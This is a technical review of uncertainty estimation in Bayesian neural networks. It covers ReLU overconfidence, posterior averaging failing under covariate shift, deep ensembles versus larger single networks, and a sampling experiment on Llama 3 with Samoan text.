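Confidence that levels off below one can still be far too high. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) traces the remaining overconfidence to the finite number of ReLU units. Far from the data, the mean of the log-odds grows in proportion to distance and their variance in proportion to the square of the distance, so the mean stays a fixed number of standard deviations from zero. The variance has to grow faster than that for the confidence to fall to one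 half.

Adding infinitely many ReLU units achieves this. Take a single input x and place units at evenly spaced points c, each of which outputs x − c once x has passed c. If their weights are independent Gaussians, scaled so that the total stays finite, the variance they add at x is proportional to

∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = x³/3

The standard deviation then grows as x to the power 1.5, while the mean grows only as x. If the extra units in the example above add a variance of δ³/100, that variance is negligible at δ = 1, but the averaged confidence falls to 0.76 at δ = 100 and to 0.54 at δ = 10,000.

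The extra units need no training, because their total contribution has a formula that developers can add to an existing network. The added functions have mean zero, so they don't change the network's average output. They also add almost no variance near the origin, where the method assumes the training data lie after centring and scaling.

This remedy lowers confidence according to an input's distance from the origin. The added variance comes from the designers' choice of prior and is almost unaffected by the training data. One could apply the same correction to a MAP network's logits without averaging over its original weights. Kristiadi and colleagues also cite an earlier method by Meinke and Hein that makes non-Bayesian networks maximally uncertain far from the data. The mathematics therefore shows that a single ReLU network needs some correction for distance, but it does not show that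 the correction must come from a posterior over the network's weights.

### A pixel that was always black

The theorems about scaled inputs concern only confidence. Under many practical shifts, accuracy matters too, because the inputs still have correct labels. A blurred photograph of a cat, for example, should still be classified as a cat. In the HMC study, the posterior average did worse than a deep ensemble on such corrupted images. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, explain why a good approximation to the posterior can perform poorly on them.

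Handwritten digits in the MNIST data set have a black border, so some pixels are zero in every training image. A weight that multiplies one of these pixels has no effect on any training prediction, so the likelihood does not depend on it. If the prior treats the weights as independent, this weight's posterior is the same as its prior. Sampling from the posterior therefore gives the weight a random value from the prior, whereas MAP training gives it the value at the prior's peak, which is zero for the usual Gaussian.

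Suppose a small network has log-odds of 2 − h for the correct class, where

h = ReLU(u + wv)

Here v is the brightness of the dead pixel, w is its weight and u is the input from all the other pixels, which is 0 for this image. The prior on w is a standard Gaussian, and every other weight is fixed. On a clean image v = 0, so MAP and the posterior average both give the correct class a probability of 0.88.

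If noise raises the pixel to v = 1, MAP still gives a probability of 0.88 because its w is zero. In the posterior, half the values of w are positive and lower the log-odds, while the negative values leave h at zero, so the average probability falls to 0.82. If 100 dead pixels all rise to 1, they add an input with a standard deviation of 10, and the average falls to 0.52. With a second hidden unit of the same kind, it falls to 0.31, so the averaged network predicts the wrong class.

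The ReLU matters because, if the log-odds were linear in w, the positive and negative values would balance, and averaging would lower the confidence without changing the predicted class.

Dead pixels are the simplest case. If two neighbouring pixels are always equal in training, the data determine the effect of their sum but not of their difference, so the difference between their two weights keeps its prior spread. Noise makes the pixels unequal, so that random difference affects the prediction. Izmailov and colleagues prove that the same holds for any linear combination of inputs that stays constant across the training set. In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filter across the image, the combination has to take the same value in every patch the filter covers.

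Their experiments fit this account. When they added noise to MNIST images along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least, the posterior average lost accuracy while the MAP network hardly changed. Along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were about equally robust. On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, the posterior average of a ResNet-20 had an accuracy of 44%, compared with 69% for MAP, although the average was more than five percentage points more accurate on clean images. On MNIST digits altered by fog or extra brightness, the posterior average of a convolutional network with a Laplace prior did no better than guessing, while a deep ensemble's accuracy stayed above 90%.

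Deep ensembles avoid the problem because each member is an approximate MAP estimate, in which weight decay has shrunk these weights to near zero. The gradient of the likelihood with respect to these weights is zero, so without a penalty, training would leave them at their random initial values.

Which method makes the better inference is debatable. The training data contain no evidence about what a dead pixel means, and the posterior represents that ignorance correctly if the prior is right. Setting the weight to zero assumes that an input that never varied is irrelevant. This is a good guess for noise in the border of a digit image, but a bad one for a warning light that never came on during training. The standard prior is wrong for images because it treats a border pixel as just as likely to matter as any other.

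Izmailov and colleagues therefore gave the first layer a prior with low variance in the directions where the training inputs vary little. They set this prior using the training images but not their labels. On CIFAR-10, it made the posterior average much more robust to noise and competitive with deep ensembles on images from another data set. The posterior average still did worse than MAP on images with altered contrast.

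The same mechanism should make small training sets risky, because more combinations of inputs stay constant by chance. Izmailov and colleagues found that Bayesian networks can do worse than MAP when data are very scarce. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) reports that Bayesian networks were better at detecting unfamiliar inputs when trained on 5,000 or fewer examples from MNIST or CIFAR-10, but it did not measure whether they classified those inputs correctly. The two findings are compatible, since random weights on unfamiliar features make predictions less accurate but also make the sampled networks' predictions differ, which can help identify unfamiliar inputs.

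### One larger network against an ensemble

Ensembles avoid the dead-pixel problem and still measure disagreement. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) asked whether ensembles' benefits on shifted data come from this disagreement. They separated the disagreement between members from the members' average uncertainty, similar to the earlier split into epistemic and aleatoric parts.

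As expected, ensemble members disagreed more on shifted images than on familiar ones, but the individual networks were also less certain on the shifted images. When the members' average uncertainty was the same, they disagreed almost equally on familiar and shifted images. Disagreement therefore gave little information about the shift beyond what one network's own confidence provided. This held for ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

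A single larger network could also match an ensemble's predictions. One wider network had nearly the same Brier score as an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks, about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected version of its test set. Both also tended to improve on one ResNet-18 for the same images, with a correlation between their gains of 0.81 across the CIFAR-10 images and 0.76 across the new ones.

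Abe and colleagues next compared performance on familiar and shifted data for over 200 single models and many ensembles. Models that performed better on familiar data also performed better on shifted data, and ensembles followed the same trend as single models, even when they combined different architectures. Ensembles were more accurate on shifted images, but only by as much as their accuracy on familiar images would predict.

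These shifts were fairly mild. The images still belonged to classes the networks had learned, so the experiments do not test whether ensembles recognise entirely new kinds of input. The comparison also matches the models on performance rather than computation, and finding a single network as good as an ensemble can take some effort.

The result is also not evidence against exact Bayesian averaging. Abe and colleagues show that in a model where exact inference is possible, predictions from the posterior do disagree more on unfamiliar data, even among inputs with the same estimated noise. They conclude that one should not treat ensemble members as true posterior samples.

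### Disagreement shrinks as networks grow

Replacing an ensemble with a larger network may also make uncertainty harder to measure. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, first considers a simple case in which many trained networks are divided into groups and each group's average prediction is treated as one model. As the groups get larger, their averages converge to the same prediction, so the disagreement between groups goes to zero.

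On the disputed cat image used earlier, the disagreement between single networks is 0.637 nats, but between random groups of 12 it is only about 0.04 nats. The rest of the disagreement is within the groups. Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 in this way and found that disagreement between groups became slightly worse at detecting images of house numbers as the groups grew.

Kirsch suggests that a wide network might behave like one of these groups, because each layer adds up contributions from many units. In ensembles of ten networks trained on MNIST, disagreement fell steadily as the networks got wider, on both digits and pictures of clothing, while accuracy stayed about the same.

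The wider networks had less disagreement but were slightly better at detecting unfamiliar pictures, as measured by the AUROC for separating digits from clothing. AUROC can rise while disagreement falls because it depends only on which inputs have more disagreement, not on how much they have. However, Mohammed Fellaji and Frédéric Pennerath found markedly worse detection in larger networks trained on CIFAR-10. Even when AUROC does not fall, lower disagreement is a problem for someone who has set a fixed threshold for when to distrust the network.

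Some theory predicts the collapse in disagreement between trained networks. Kirsch argues that in the neural tangent kernel limit, which describes certain infinitely wide networks, training leads to the same function from every random start. This is true only if the networks' initial outputs are negligible. Otherwise, each network keeps part of its initial random function away from the training data, so the trained networks still disagree there.

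To test the hypothesis, Kirsch extracted ten smaller networks from one wide MNIST network by learning which of its weights to keep in each. The smaller networks disagreed with each other nearly as much as ten separately trained wide networks did, but their averaged prediction was worse at detecting unfamiliar pictures than the original network's output. Splitting large pretrained image models into predictions for separate parts of the picture gave mixed results, and Kirsch says that none of this proves that wide networks are hidden ensembles.

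Papamarkou and colleagues cite this work for the argument that a posterior over weights may represent epistemic uncertainty poorly when a network has far more weights than its data can determine. However, the experiments in the cited work used networks trained by ordinary optimisation. A sampler keeps the prior's spread in directions the data leave undetermined, so posterior samples might disagree where trained networks agree.

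### Llama 3 and text in Samoan

Duffield, Donatella and colleagues ran the largest sampling experiment on unfamiliar inputs in *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (2024). They fine-tuned the 218 million weights in Llama 3's last attention layer on school science textbooks. They ran ten chains of stochastic-gradient HMC, which uses small batches of data, and kept the final weights from each. For comparison, they fine-tuned one model with ordinary SGD and another with a single chain of the same sampler.

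The test used 100 scientific statements in English, each with its last word removed, and the same statements translated into Samoan. A good measure of uncertainty should be higher on the Samoan text.

| | Original Llama 3 | SGD | One chain | Ten chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, total uncertainty | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| AUROC, epistemic uncertainty | – | – | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| Loss on English | 4.68 | 4.20 | 4.28 | 4.40 |
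| Loss on Samoan | 11.41 | 9.87 | 9.98 | 9.83 |

The detection score rose from 0.80 with the SGD model to 0.95 with ten chains. Sommer and Rügamer list these two numbers as evidence for sampling, but averaging over ten models raised the score from 0.80 to 0.90, and switching from total to epistemic uncertainty raised it to 0.95. With 100 statements in each language, the last two scores have standard errors of about 0.02, so the second gain is less certain than the first.

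Sampling also raised the loss on English from 4.20 to 4.40, so the typical probability of the correct word was about 18% lower. The SGD loss varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.14, so this difference could be due to chance.

The single chain's epistemic score of 0.17 is much worse than guessing, which would score about 0.5. It means that the samples usually disagreed more on the English statements than on the Samoan ones. Duffield and colleagues suggest that the chain stayed near one peak, so its samples were too similar. That explains why disagreement was low, but not why it was usually lower on the Samoan statements. Epistemic uncertainty from a poor set of samples can therefore be higher on familiar inputs than on unfamiliar ones.

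The experiment lacks an ensemble of ten SGD models, so the improvement could come from having ten models rather than from sampling the posterior. Duffield and colleagues note that with a lot of data the sampler's added noise becomes very small, which makes the two methods similar. Samoan is also an easy case, because a language identification program could separate the two sets of statements, and so might the probability that the original Llama 3 assigns to the words in each statement.

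### What would settle the question for large models

Testing whether sampling helps would require repeating the Llama 3 experiment with ten SGD models, ten sampled models and one larger model that uses about as much computation as either group. If the sampled models do no better than the SGD models, the benefit comes from ensembling. If the larger model does as well as both groups, even an ensemble is unnecessary. The comparison should also include a single model with a detector of unfamiliar inputs that takes little compute.

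The test inputs should range from slightly to very unfamiliar and have answers that researchers can check. For a model fine-tuned on biology and physics, the inputs could include chemistry questions in English, the same questions with spelling errors, and translations into languages absent from the fine-tuning data. Researchers should not use these inputs to choose the prior, the temperature or any other setting.

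Detection scores alone are not enough to judge a method, because a method can become uncertain on unfamiliar inputs by making its predictions worse, as in the dead-pixel example. A better measure would let each method decline the same share of questions, say 20%, and count the errors in the rest. Researchers could also repeat the analysis by Abe and colleagues to check whether disagreement between models predicts errors among questions on which a single model is equally confident. If it does not, measuring epistemic uncertainty adds nothing to a single model's confidence as a predictor of errors.

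The experiment would need several model sizes. Sommer and Rügamer recommend focusing on networks and adapters with between hundreds of thousands and tens of millions of weights, where flexible sampling is practical. If the sampled models' advantage held steady or grew across that range, there would be good reason to use sampling in larger models. If it shrank towards zero as width increased, as Kirsch's hypothesis suggests it might, a developer with a much larger model would probably do better to use the computation for a separate detector or more varied training data.
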